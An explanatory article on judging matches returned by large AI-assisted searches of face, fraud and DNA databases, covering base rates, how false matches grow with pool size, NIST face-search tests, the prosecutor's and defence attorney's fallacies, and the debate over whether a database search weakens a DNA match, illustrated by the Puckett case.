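# How to weigh a match that an AI found by searching a very large pool

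## What a hit is and how base-rate errors arise

Police forces, banks and government agencies use AI systems to search very large collections of faces, accounts and claims. The system compares every record with something an investigator already has, such as a still from a security camera, and returns the records that resemble it. A person must then decide how much to trust the result. Forensic statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, first with blood groups and hairs and later with DNA databases, and most of their reasoning also applies to newer kinds of search. The main difficulty is that a search through millions of records can return convincing matches even when all of them are wrong.

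### From pool to hit

A search's pool is the set of n records it compares. In a face search, the pool might be a file of police photographs. The trace is then a camera image from a crime scene, and the source is the person whose face the camera caught. Software compares the trace with each record and produces a similarity score, which rates how alike the two are. The score is not a probability, so a "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance of being right. The operator sets a threshold, and every record that scores above it is a hit. Some systems instead return a fixed number of top-scoring records, so they produce hits even when the source is not in the pool.

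Two rates describe how well the search works. Recall is the share of true matches that it finds or, for a single source, the chance that the source comes back as a hit if it is in the pool. The false match probability, p, is the chance that a given innocent candidate matches. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the search returns fewer innocent people but misses the source more often. Judging a hit requires a different number, precision, which is the share of hits that are right. Precision can't be calculated from recall and p alone, because it also depends on how many innocent records the search covered.

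Even a correct hit identifies only the source of a trace, so the probability that the matched person is the source is not the probability that they are guilty. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) points out that a person's DNA may be at a crime scene for innocent reasons or because somebody planted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) therefore separates the question of who left a trace from the questions of what that person did and whether it was a crime.

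### A million records and one source

Suppose that a pool of 1,000,000 people contains the source, that the chance p of an innocent person matching is 1 in 100,000, and that the search has a 95% chance of finding the source. On average, the 999,999 innocent people produce about 10 false hits and the source produces 0.95 of a hit. So about 9% of hits are right (0.95 out of roughly 10.95).

In 100 such searches for 100 different crimes, investigators would receive about 1,095 hits. Of these, 95 would be the right person and 1,000 would be people who had nothing to do with the trace. This is the favorable case, because it assumes the source is always in the pool. If the source is not in the pool, each search still returns about ten false hits, and its precision is zero.

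The 9% is an average over lists of different lengths. A lone hit would be far more likely to be right than a hit on a list of fifteen, since at most one of the fifteen can be right. With these numbers, though, a search would almost never return just one hit.

Suppose instead that witnesses and phone records have narrowed the possible sources to ten people, all equally likely, and that detectives run the same software on just one of them. He matches. An innocent person would match in only one of 100,000 such tests, and combined with the one-in-ten starting probability, this makes the probability that he is the source about 99.99%. The software, the threshold and even the similarity score may be identical to those in the search of a million, but the detectives knew more before they made the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues compare a database search to a lottery, in which the chance that some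 ticket in a large pile matches the winning combination may not be tiny, even though each ticket's chance is.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

Bayes's rule is the theorem that governs how far new evidence should move a probability, and it covers both of these cases. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, write it in a form that suits legal questions:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

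Odds are another way of writing a probability, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The hypothesis here is that a particular person is the source. Its prior, or base rate, is how probable it was before anyone knew of the match. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior is how probable the hypothesis is given both the prior and the likelihood ratio.

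For a hit, the likelihood ratio is recall divided by p, which in the running example is 0.95 divided by 0.00001, or 95,000. Before the search, each person in the pool had prior odds of 1 to 999,999 of being the source. Multiplying by 95,000 gives posterior odds of about 95 to 1,000, or a probability of about 9% (95/1,095). For the suspect who was one of ten, the prior odds were 1 to 9, so the same likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of more than 10,000 to 1.

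So the evidence is very strong, and equally strong in both cases, but not strong enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. Mortera and Dawid note that prior odds may reasonably vary from one juror to another, and that courts therefore often have forensic experts report only a likelihood ratio, leaving the prior to whoever decides the case. This works only if that person knows there is a prior to supply. There is a long dispute over DNA databases about whether having searched should also change the weight of the match itself.

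Dividing the base rate by the false alarm rate gives a rough estimate of the chance that a hit is real. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) describe this shortcut in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* for cases where the thing sought is rare, the test seldom misses it, and false alarms greatly outnumber true ones. Here, one in a million divided by one in 100,000 is 10%, close to the exact 8.7%.

### Searching for a person and screening for conduct

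A DNA stain or a face in a photograph usually has one source, so a search for that source can return at most one correct hit. If investigators establish by other means that one of the hits is the source, they can rule out all the others.

A bank that screens its accounts for fraud is looking for a pattern of conduct, not for the one person who left a trace, so any number of accounts may deserve a flag, including none. Showing that one flagged customer is a fraudster does not clear the next one. The prior for each account is the share of all accounts that are fraudulent. Often nobody knows that share, because undetected fraud does not appear in the bank's records. Recall is hard to measure for the same reason.

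Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 accounts with a rule that catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest customers. The table shows the result for three guesses at how common fraud is, alongside the running example.

| Search of 1,000,000 records | True cases in the pool | Right hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace, p = 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| Fraud rule, p = 1 in 100 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
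| Fraud rule, p = 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Fraud rule, p = 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

With 1,000 fraudsters in the pool, the rule has the same precision as the face search. It wrongly flags innocent people a thousand times as often, but true cases are also a thousand times as common, so the two differences cancel. The three fraud rows describe the same rule. A vendor who tests it on a sample in which 5% of accounts are fraudulent can truthfully report that five in six flags are right, but a bank with far less fraud will find that nearly all of its flags are wrong.

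The same is true of medical tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and correctly gives a negative result to 98% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, 2% of positive results are correct, compared with about 82% if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected.

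### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named two opposite mistakes that lawyers make with such numbers. An experienced deputy district attorney had insisted to one of them that the probability of guilt is one minus the frequency of the matching characteristic. By this reasoning, if 10% of people have the blood type found at the scene, a defendant who has it is 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann called this the prosecutor's fallacy. The mistake is to treat the share of innocent people who match as if it were the share of matching people who are innocent.

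In the running example, the search returns about eleven hits, but there is only one source. The fallacy would give each hit a 99.999% chance of being the source, which is impossible.

Thompson and Schumann illustrate the error with briefcases. Suppose that all lawyers own a briefcase and that one person in ten in the general population does. It does not follow that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, because people who are not lawyers are so much more numerous. In their example of an ordinary suspect, the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 20%. A match on a blood type that 10% of people share should raise it to 71%, well short of the prosecutor's 90%.

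A famous example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the trial of Malcolm and Janet Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician testified that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of sharing the robbers' described features, which included a beard, a blond ponytail and a yellow convertible. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California later reversed the conviction, partly because the calculation treated features such as a beard and a mustache as independent. Even if 1 in 12 million had been the correct probability that an innocent couple would match, with a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 6 million, the probability of guilt given the match would have been only about 70%.

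Thompson and Schumann expected the prosecutor's fallacy to do little harm when fewer than 1% of people share the characteristic, because the fallacious and correct answers are then both close to certainty. That is true for a suspect against whom there is already some evidence, but not for a match found by a large search. In the running example, p is a thousand times smaller than 1%, yet the fallacious answer is about 91 percentage points too high because the prior is even smaller than p.

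The defence attorney's fallacy is the mistake of treating a match as worthless because many other people would match too. For example, a lawyer may argue that if 1% of people have the blood type, a city of a million has 10,000 of them, so it means nothing that the defendant is one. In the running example, the lawyer would point to the ten other people in the pool who match. The count is correct, but the hit has still raised this person's chance of being the source from one in a million to 9%, and further evidence can raise it much more. Suppose investigators learn independently that the source must be one of 100 people who held a key to the building, including the person who matched. The expected number of false matches among the other 99 is about one in a thousand, so the probability that the hit is right rises to about 99.9%. The ten false hits elsewhere in the pool no longer matter, because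 hardly any of those people will have had a key.

When a match is the only evidence, the defence lawyer's way of counting gives the right probability. Mortera and Dawid show this with a puzzle about a murder on an island with 101 inhabitants. The murderer has a characteristic that 0.4% of people share, and the police arrest an islander at random and find that he has it. The prosecutor claims a 99.6% probability of guilt. The defence replies that 0.4 further matches are expected among the 100 other islanders, so the probability that the arrested man is guilty is 1 in 1.4, or 71%. Bayes's rule also gives 71%. Counting the expected false matches is therefore the correct method for someone who has a hit from a massive search and no other evidence. It is an error to discard the match, or to keep counting people whom other evidence has ruled out.

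### How people handle base rates

Ignoring the prior is a common error that psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, or base-rate neglect. In a classic test, researchers asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was 95%. Only 11 gave the correct answer of 2%, according to Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000), in *Communicating Statistical Information*.

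People answer such questions correctly more often when they get the same facts as counts of people, called natural frequencies. Hoffrage and colleagues describe an experiment on bowel cancer screening in which 1 of 24 physicians answered correctly from percentages and 16 of another 24 did so from counts. They also gave two rape case files, each with a DNA match and little other evidence, to 27 professionals about to qualify as judges and 127 law students. When the statistics were given as probabilities, 13% of the professionals correctly worked out how likely the defendant was to be the source. With counts, 68% did. The share who voted to convict also fell, from 45% to 32% among the professionals and from 55% to 33% among the students.

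The wording also affects which fallacy people commit. Thompson and Schumann had 144 undergraduates judge a robbery suspect whose hair matched a hair in the robber's mask. One group read that an innocent suspect would have only a 2% chance of matching, and 22% of that group put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the answer given by the prosecutor's fallacy. The other group read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 4% gave that answer. More of the second group ignored the match altogether (17% against 8%), though that difference was only marginally significant.

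The students in these experiments tended to give the match too little weight. In one, they put the probability of the suspect's guilt at 63% on average, although combining their own earlier estimates with the match should have given 93%. In another, 68.5% of the 73 students accepted a written version of the defence attorney's fallacy as correct reasoning, while 29% accepted the prosecutor's. But these suspects had come to police attention for other reasons and had priors of roughly 10% to 25%. Answers to the Harvard question, where the prior was 1 in 1,000, were far too high. A massive search is much more like the Harvard question than the robbery, so people will probably believe its hits too readily.

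Stating the problem in counts instead of probabilities helps, but many people still can't solve it. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and found that, on average, 4% of participants succeeded with probabilities and 24% with counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) looked for the reason in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* and found that many people translated the counts back into percentages before calculating, and so lost the benefit.

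Practice seems to help somewhat. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 laypeople problems stated as counts. Depending on the group, 32% to 49% of answers were right at first and 54% to 74% after six practice problems, and most of the gain lasted more than a week. Highlighted text and animations gave no consistent further benefit. Professional knowledge doesn't reliably prevent errors. When Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight diagnostic problems stated as percentages, 65% to 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence.

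In all of these experiments, participants had every number they needed. An investigator who is given a face and a similarity score, but not the number of records searched or how often innocent people match, cannot do the calculation in either format.

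## How false hits multiply as the pool grows

The ten or so false hits in the running example come from multiplying the size of the pool by the false match probability. A search that covers n innocent people, each with a false match probability of p, returns np false hits on average. This holds even when one person's match makes another's more likely, as it may for brothers.

An innocent person fails to match with probability 1−p. If the comparisons are independent, all n people fail to match with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one false hit is 1−(1−p)^n. The table gives both quantities for two values of p. For the larger p, it also gives the precision, again assuming that the source is in the pool and recall is 95%.

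| Innocent people in the pool | False hits, p = 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one | Precision | False hits, p = 1 in 10 million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 90% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 49% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 100 | nearly 100% | 0.9% | 1 | 63% |
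| 100 million | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |

When np, the pool size n times the chance p of a false match in each comparison, is well below 1, it almost equals the chance of at least one false hit. As np rises above 1, that chance levels off near 100%, but the expected number of false hits keeps growing in proportion to the pool. Software with a p one hundred times smaller can search a pool one hundred times larger with about the same chance of a false hit.

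Repeated searches have the same effect as a larger pool. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, Grother (2026) gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against photographs of 500 known cheats. If p is 1 in a million, each honest visitor has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, but 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms.

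### When the source is not in the pool

These formulas apply to searches with a threshold. Other searches return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight highest-scoring faces, however low their scores are. If the source is not in the pool, every candidate is wrong. Grother therefore puts the software's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%, which leaves the person reviewing the list as the only safeguard.

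Ranking faces more accurately can't solve this problem. Suppose the person sought is in the pool in 30% of searches, and the software ranks that person first in 99% of those searches. The top candidate is then right in just under 30% of all searches, and perfect ranking would raise that only to 30%. An investigator therefore needs some idea of how often the people sought are in the pool, and usually nobody knows.

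Researchers have tried to estimate from the search results whether the source is in the pool. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a classifier that makes this prediction about the top candidate. It worked with four face matchers, both on clear photographs and on ones the researchers had degraded with blur, low resolution or sunglasses. Such a warning could prevent some false hits, but the classifier also makes errors.

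### Why the best wrong candidate looks more convincing

If every innocent person in a country were ranked by how closely they resemble the face in a camera still, a random pool of 500 of them would contain, on average, one person from the top 1 in 500. A random pool of a million would contain, on average, one from the top 1 in a million, who is likely to look much more like the person in the still. Forensic examiners call such a candidate a close non-match.

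The same formula gives the chance that the best wrong candidate in a pool of n people scores above some level. If a share q of innocent people would score above that level, the chance is 1−(1−q)^n. As n grows, it becomes likely that at least one innocent person will get even a very high score.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched for eight men in pools of US police photographs that contained no pictures of those men. They used pools of three sizes and recorded how similar the top candidate was to the man sought. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity rose from 0.181 for a pool of 500 photographs to 0.249 for 5,000 and 0.406 for about 24,000. The difference between the smallest and largest pools was statistically significant, but the one between the two smaller pools was not.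 The last increase also seems too big for pool size alone to explain, since making the pool about five times larger raised the score more than making it ten times larger had. Part of that increase may be because the largest pool came from a later release of the photograph collection.

Argueta and colleagues cite a study by Pangelinan and others in which the scores of wrong candidates rose as the pool grew, while the scores of true matches barely changed. This narrows the gap between the two, and a score that would be unusual in a small pool becomes common in a large one. People also find close non-matches harder to reject than random strangers.

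A larger pool is also more likely to contain the source's relatives. In searches of 12 million police photographs, some candidates counted as wrong scored as high as true matches. Grother attributes these to twins, siblings and filing errors, where the hit is correct but the person is listed under two identities.

False hits increase most when the pool gains people who resemble the source in sex, age and ethnic background. Argueta and colleagues point out that doubling the number of men in a pool makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. A pool's total size can therefore be a misleading guide to how many plausible lookalikes it contains.

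### What NIST's face search tests show

NIST tests face search software from many companies on the same photographs and publishes two error rates. The false positive identification rate, or FPIR, is the share of searches for people who are not in the pool that still return at least one hit above the threshold. It is the measured version of 1−(1−p)^n. The miss rate is the share of searches for people who are in the pool that fail to find them, so it equals one minus recall. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the miss rate as depending on the pool size, the threshold and the number of candidates someone examines.

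The best software has very low error rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.001 for software from the Japanese company NEC. In 2025 NEC had the lowest error rate, 0.07%, on a pool of 12 million police photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In the latest round, in August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) came first in most scenarios, including the search of 12 million. Its errors on visa and border photographs were more than 40% lower than in its 2025 entry.

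This software is far more accurate than the software in the running example. To keep the FPIR at 0.001 in a pool of 12 million, p must be about 1 in 12 billion. Suppose only 1 in 100 of the people sought is in the pool. With a miss rate of 0.15%, about 999 of 100,000 searches would find the right person and 99 would return false hits, so about 91% of the searches that returned anything would be correct. If half of the people sought were in the pool, the figure would be about 99.9%. A hit above a high threshold can therefore deserve a lot of trust even when the pool is very large, as long as the photographs are good.

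Most face search software compares the trace with each record separately. Grother notes that for this software, a pool ten times larger makes a false hit about ten times as likely, as long as that chance is small. The operator can raise the threshold to compensate, but the search will then miss more true matches. If the threshold stays the same, so does the miss rate, because adding strangers to the pool doesn't change the source's own score. But an investigator who looks only at the top candidate will miss the source more often, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a lookalike who outranks the source. Argueta and colleagues cite tests by Vareto and others on pools of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by roughly the same amount each time the pool grew by a given factor.

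A significant minority of programs work differently. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that they adjust the scores of the best wrong candidates so that the FPIR stays about the same as the pool grows. In effect, p shrinks as n increases. Testers can't predict the false hits of such a program by multiplying n by a p measured on single pairs of photographs, so they have to run searches on pools of different sizes.

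All these results depend on the quality of the image. A poor photograph makes the source harder to find and can also make false matches more likely. In Grother's tests, pairs of different people received high similarity scores when their faces were reduced to 32 by 24 pixels. Turning the head away from the camera also raises the rates of both misses and false matches. An operator who chose a threshold using clear portraits will therefore get a larger p from a blurry still at the same threshold. If blur raised p from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false hit in a pool of a million would go from 9.5% to near certainty.

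Some difficult images cause less trouble than expected. In one of Grother's demonstrations, a 2004 portrait sat in a pool with 12 million other people. Searches using photographs of the same man from as late as 2021, and even one in profile, returned it as the top candidate with a high score. Children are much harder to match. In a pool of 1.6 million, Clearview AI's software missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had first been photographed ten years earlier, in their early teens.

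### Comparing every record with every other

Some searches compare every record in the pool with every other, rather than one trace with the pool, for example to find people who hold two driving licences or voters who share a name and birthdate. A pool of n records contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A million records make about 500 billion pairs. If p, the chance that a comparison produces a false match, is 1 in 100,000, about five million pairs would match falsely.

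The birthday problem is the classic illustration of how chance matches multiply as a pool grows. In a group of only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is better than even, because 23 people make 253 pairs. The chance that somebody in the group shares one particular person's birthday is much smaller.

A forensic DNA profile records a person's genetic variants at a set of places on the genome, called loci. In 2001 a forensic scientist reported that two unrelated men in an Arizona DNA database, one white and one black, matched at nine of their 13 loci. Andersen, Curran and Tvedebrink (2025) explain in *Empirical testing of DNA match probabilities* that three of the other loci matched partially and one did not match at all, which would have ruled out either man as the source of the other's DNA. But the estimated chance that a random white person would have this nine-locus profile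 was 1 in 754 million, and the database held only 65,493 profiles. A later search of the whole database found 122 pairs that matched at nine loci.

Early critics took such matches as a sign that the official probabilities were badly wrong. Multiplying the 65,493 profiles by 1 in 754 million gives an expected number of matches of about 1/11,500. Andersen and colleagues identify two mistakes in this reasoning. One is that it counts profiles, when the search compared pairs of profiles, of which there were 2,144,633,778. In *The Rarity of DNA Profiles*, Weir (2007) applies the same 1 in 754 million to every pair and calculates a 94% chance of at least one match.

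The other mistake was to use the probability of one particular profile at nine particular loci. The search would have counted any shared profile at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine loci from 13. Taking this into account, Weir expected 163 pairs with nine full matches, three partial matches and one mismatch, the exact pattern found in 2001. That figure includes a cautious allowance for shared ancestry, which makes matches more likely.

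Weir's calculations with the cautious allowance for shared ancestry predict about 540 pairs that match at exactly nine loci. With no allowance, multiplying the match probabilities for the separate loci gives roughly 105. The actual count, 122, is much closer to the lower figure. The comparison is rough because the calculation uses data on white Americans and assumes that nobody in the database is closely related. But Weir had also examined an Australian database of 15,000 profiles and found that calculations with a very small allowance for shared ancestry fit it very well.

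The Arizona matches therefore did not refute the DNA statistics. A random match probability is the chance that an unrelated person shares one given profile, such as that of a stain, not an estimate of how often some pair in a database would match at some nine loci. Matches at all 13 loci are far rarer. Even with the cautious allowance, Weir puts the chance of finding one among 65,493 unrelated people at 1 in 20,000. Relatives are a greater concern, since two full siblings have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of matching at all 13 loci, compared with about 1 in 50 trillion for two unrelated people.

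### Comparisons nobody counts

In a database search, somebody can at least look up n. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) describes an examination that looks like a single comparison but involves many. To find out whether a particular tool cut a wire from a crime scene, an examiner uses the tool to cut a sheet of the same metal, then slides the end of the wire along that cut under a microscope, looking for a place where the scratches line up. Each position is another chance for a false match.

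Their example is a 15 mm blade and a wire 2 mm thick. The wire fits into 7.5 non-overlapping positions along the cut, and the blade leaves marks on two edges, so the examiner makes at least 15 comparisons. Software that slides the wire along one pixel at a time makes about 40,000. These overlap heavily, so 40,000 is an upper bound on the number of independent comparisons.

Nobody had measured error rates for wire cuts, so Vanderplas and colleagues used rates from three studies of similar scratches, such as those on bullets. These rates ranged from 0.45% to 7.24%, with a pooled average of 2%. The table applies 1−(1−p)^n to these rates.

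| Error rate for one comparison | Chance of a false match in 15 | In 100 | In 1,000 | Most comparisons that keep the chance below about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.24% | 68% | 99.9% | 100% | 1 |
| 2% (pooled) | 26% | 86.7% | 100% | 5 |
| 0.7% | 10% | 50.7% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 0.45% | 6.5% | 36.6% | 98.9% | 23 |

These figures rely on borrowed rates, so they could be too high or too low. Examiners have to line up bullets too, so the published rates may already include some hidden comparisons, and multiplying them again would exaggerate the problem. But *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates* (Vanderplas, 2025) says 2% is probably too low for wires, because their marks are shorter and depend more on the angle of the cut. Either way, the calculation casts doubt on testimony like that of an expert in a pipe-bomb trial, who said that three of the defendant's tools were the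 only ones in the world that could have made certain marks. Vanderplas's own house contains about 982 cm of easily accessible blade that might cut wire, enough for some 4,900 separate positions of a 2 mm wire.

Face searches can also involve comparisons that nobody counts. An investigator may try several stills from the same video, or search a second database after the first returns nothing. Grother describes a procedure in which a search at a threshold of 45 finds nobody, so the user lowers the threshold to 42 and gets two leads. The false match probability for those leads is the higher one at 42, even though the user first searched at 45.

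Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners report the total length or area of the surfaces they compared, and that researchers measure how error rates change with it. If a database is used at any stage of an investigation, they also want the report to state how many items the search covered, how many results it returned and how many of those an examiner compared by hand. Suppose a firearms examiner searches 1,000 entries in a ballistics database, asks for the 20 closest and examines five of them. A report that mentioned only the five would understate the number of comparisons by a factor of 200.

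## Whether searching a database weakens a DNA match

Statisticians and lawyers have argued since the early 1990s over whether a DNA match is worth less if the police found it by searching a database. It may seem so, because larger databases return more false hits. One side wanted to multiply the random match probability, p, by the number of profiles searched, n, before a jury heard it. For a database of 338,000 people, this turns a chance of one in a million into about one in three. The other side said that p needed no such adjustment, and that the search makes the match slightly stronger.

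Both methods give the same probability that the matching person is the source if they start from the same assumptions. But someone who combines a number from one method with a number from the other can be wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Both sides mostly discuss searches that return exactly one match. They also assume that the source's own profile always matches, that the laboratory makes no mistakes and that the people involved are unrelated. Any of these assumptions can fail in a real case.

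### Why a search might weaken the match

The National Research Council (NRC), which advises the US government on science, published two reports on DNA evidence. The first, in 1992, recommended that juries not hear about a database match. The police could use the match as a lead and take a fresh sample from the person it pointed to. The laboratory would then test loci that the search had not used, and only those results would count at trial. The committee reasoned that a search tests many hypotheses instead of one. If 1 person in 10,000 has a certain profile, a database of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of containing a coincidental match.

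The second report, in 1996, found this rule hard to apply. Its chapter on the subject, the National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, explains that a search may need many loci to avoid returning several people, and that a small stain may not contain enough DNA to test additional loci. The chapter recommends multiplying p by the number of profiles searched instead. If only some profiles are relevant, such as those of men when the stain is semen, the multiplier is the number of relevant profiles.

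The chapter's argument is an analogy with coins. If someone tosses 20 coins, the chance that all 20 land heads is about one in a million, so 20 heads would be good evidence that the coins are biased. But if someone repeats the experiment enough times, 20 heads will come up even with fair coins. Searching a database is like repeating the experiment. The statistician therefore supposes that the source is not in the database and asks how likely it is that somebody in it would match anyway. That chance is at most np. If it is tiny, the statistician rejects the supposition and concludes that the matching person left the stain.

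In 1999 the statistician Anders Stockmarr reached a similar recommendation by a different argument, which *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) describes. Before the search, nobody had reason to single out the person who matched, so the hypothesis that this person is the source came from the data. Stockmarr objected to using the same data to measure support for that hypothesis. He replaced it with one that anyone could have stated beforehand, that the source is somewhere in the database.

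The likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is easy to work out if everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source. If the source is in the database, that person is certain to match, so the probability of a single match is the probability that the other n−1 people do not match, which is (1−p)^(n−1). If the source is elsewhere, any one of the n people could match by chance, so the probability of a single match is np(1−p)^(n−1). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/(np). For a suspect whom the police already had, the ratio is 1/p, so the search seems to have made the evidence n times weaker.

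### Why a search might strengthen it

In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, Balding and Donnelly (1996) rejected both the 1992 rule and multiplying by n. They pointed out that a court tries one person, not a database. The defendant's profile was certain to match if he is the source, and had probability p of matching if he is not. Neither probability depends on how many other people the police checked.

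The other comparisons do tell the court something, which is that n−1 people who might have left the stain did not. Whatever suspicion fell on them now falls on everyone who remains, including the defendant. Suppose N people could have left the stain, all equally likely, and n of them are in the database. The likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the defendant is the source is then

(1/p) × (N−1)/(N−n)

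If the database contains 1% of the possible sources, the search strengthens the match by about 1%. If it contains half of them, the search doubles the likelihood ratio. The search also has a much smaller effect in the same direction, because each person who doesn't match is a little more evidence that the profile is rare.

Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, made the same case against the 1996 report and offered a different coin analogy. Someone drops a coin known to be biased into a piggy bank of ordinary ones. A tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin 20 times. One lands heads every time, and the rest land heads about half the time. This is strong evidence that the tester has found the biased coin, and the ordinary results from the others strengthen it slightly.

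The two analogies differ in what we know at the start. In the NRC's version, there may be no biased coin, so more tosses only mean more chances to be misled. A DNA stain certainly has exactly one source, so ruling out one person makes everyone else more likely to be the source.

Donnelly and Friedman agree that the whole case against a defendant is often weaker after a search, but they attribute this to the lack of other evidence, not to a defect in the match. There is usually other evidence against an ordinary suspect, such as a witness or a motive, and very little of it is enough to outweigh the benefit of clearing other people through a search. Even if the database held half of all possible sources, an ordinary suspect whom other evidence made more than twice as likely as the average person to have left the stain would still be a more probable source than someone found by the search.

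Their example shows how far apart the recommendations are. A search of 100,000 profiles finds one match, at loci where p is 1 in 10 million. The laboratory then tests other loci, where p is 1 in a million, and the suspect matches there too. Under the 1992 rule, the jury would hear "1 in a million". Donnelly and Friedman would combine the two tests and tell it "1 in 10 trillion". Multiplying that combined figure by the size of the database, as the 1996 report recommends, gives 1 in 100 million.

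### The probability after a single match

A juror or detective wants to know the probability that the matching person is the source. If there are N equally likely possible sources and n of them are in the database, a single match has only two explanations.

One possibility is that the suspect left the stain, which has a prior probability of 1/N. If so, the suspect is certain to match, and the probability that none of the other n−1 people in the database match is (1−p)^(n−1).

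The other possibility is that someone outside the database left the DNA, which has a prior probability of (N−n)/N. In that case the suspect matched by chance, with probability p, and the other n−1 people again failed to match, with probability (1−p)^(n−1). Nobody else in the database can be the source, because that person would have matched.

Both explanations contain the factors 1/N and (1−p)^(n−1), which cancel. The posterior odds that the suspect is the source are therefore 1 to (N−n)p, and the probability is

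1/(1+(N−n)p)

Here (N−n)p is the expected number of matches among the people nobody has checked. The formula compares the one known match, the suspect, with that number. In the island puzzle, the police tested one man out of 101, so n is 1 and the formula again gives 1/1.4, or 71%.

The size of the database matters only because it reduces the number of people left to check. If the number of possible sources outside the database stays the same, a lone match has the same posterior probability of being the source whether the police searched a thousand people or a million.

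If the search returns k matches instead of one, each has a probability of 1/(k+(N−n)p) of being right, again assuming that everyone was equally likely beforehand. Two matches can't both be right, so neither can have a probability above 50% without other evidence.

### The Puckett case

In December 1972, somebody killed Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in her San Francisco apartment. About thirty years later, the police recovered DNA from sperm on an old slide and searched for the profile in California's database of convicted offenders, which then had profiles of 338,000 people. The search returned one name, John Puckett, a 70-year-old man with a history of rape. He had not been a suspect in 1972. *DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, 2008) covered the case in the Los Angeles Times, and *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (Washington Monthly, 2010) describes the trial in detail.

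The DNA had deteriorated so badly that the laboratory could read only five and a half of the usual 13 loci. These were too few to search the database. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* reports that an analyst therefore added two and a half more from readings so faint that they were inconclusive. The jury heard that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. The judge did not let the defence say that a database search had identified Puckett, or that multiplying 1 in 1.1 million by 338,000 gives about one in three. The jury convicted him in 2008.

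Nobody established how many people could have left the stain. Suppose 2 million people could have, including everyone in the database, and all were equally likely to be the source before the DNA evidence was considered. We would then expect about 1.5 of the 1,662,000 people outside the database to match, so the probability that Puckett was the source would be 1/2.5, or about 40%. The table shows how each side's likelihood ratio leads to this figure.

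| | Puckett is the source | Someone in the database is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to N−1, or 1 to 1,999,999 | n to N−n, or about 1 to 4.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | (1/p) × (N−1)/(N−n), or about 1.32 million | 1/(np), or about 3.25 |
| Posterior odds | about 0.66 to 1 | about 0.66 to 1 |
| Posterior probability | 40% | 40% |

Before the search, it is far more likely that the database contains the source than that one particular person in it is the source. Once the search has returned only Puckett, the two hypotheses are equivalent, because if the source is in the database it must be him. Stockmarr's method starts with a much higher prior and multiplies it by a much smaller likelihood ratio, and the differences cancel exactly.

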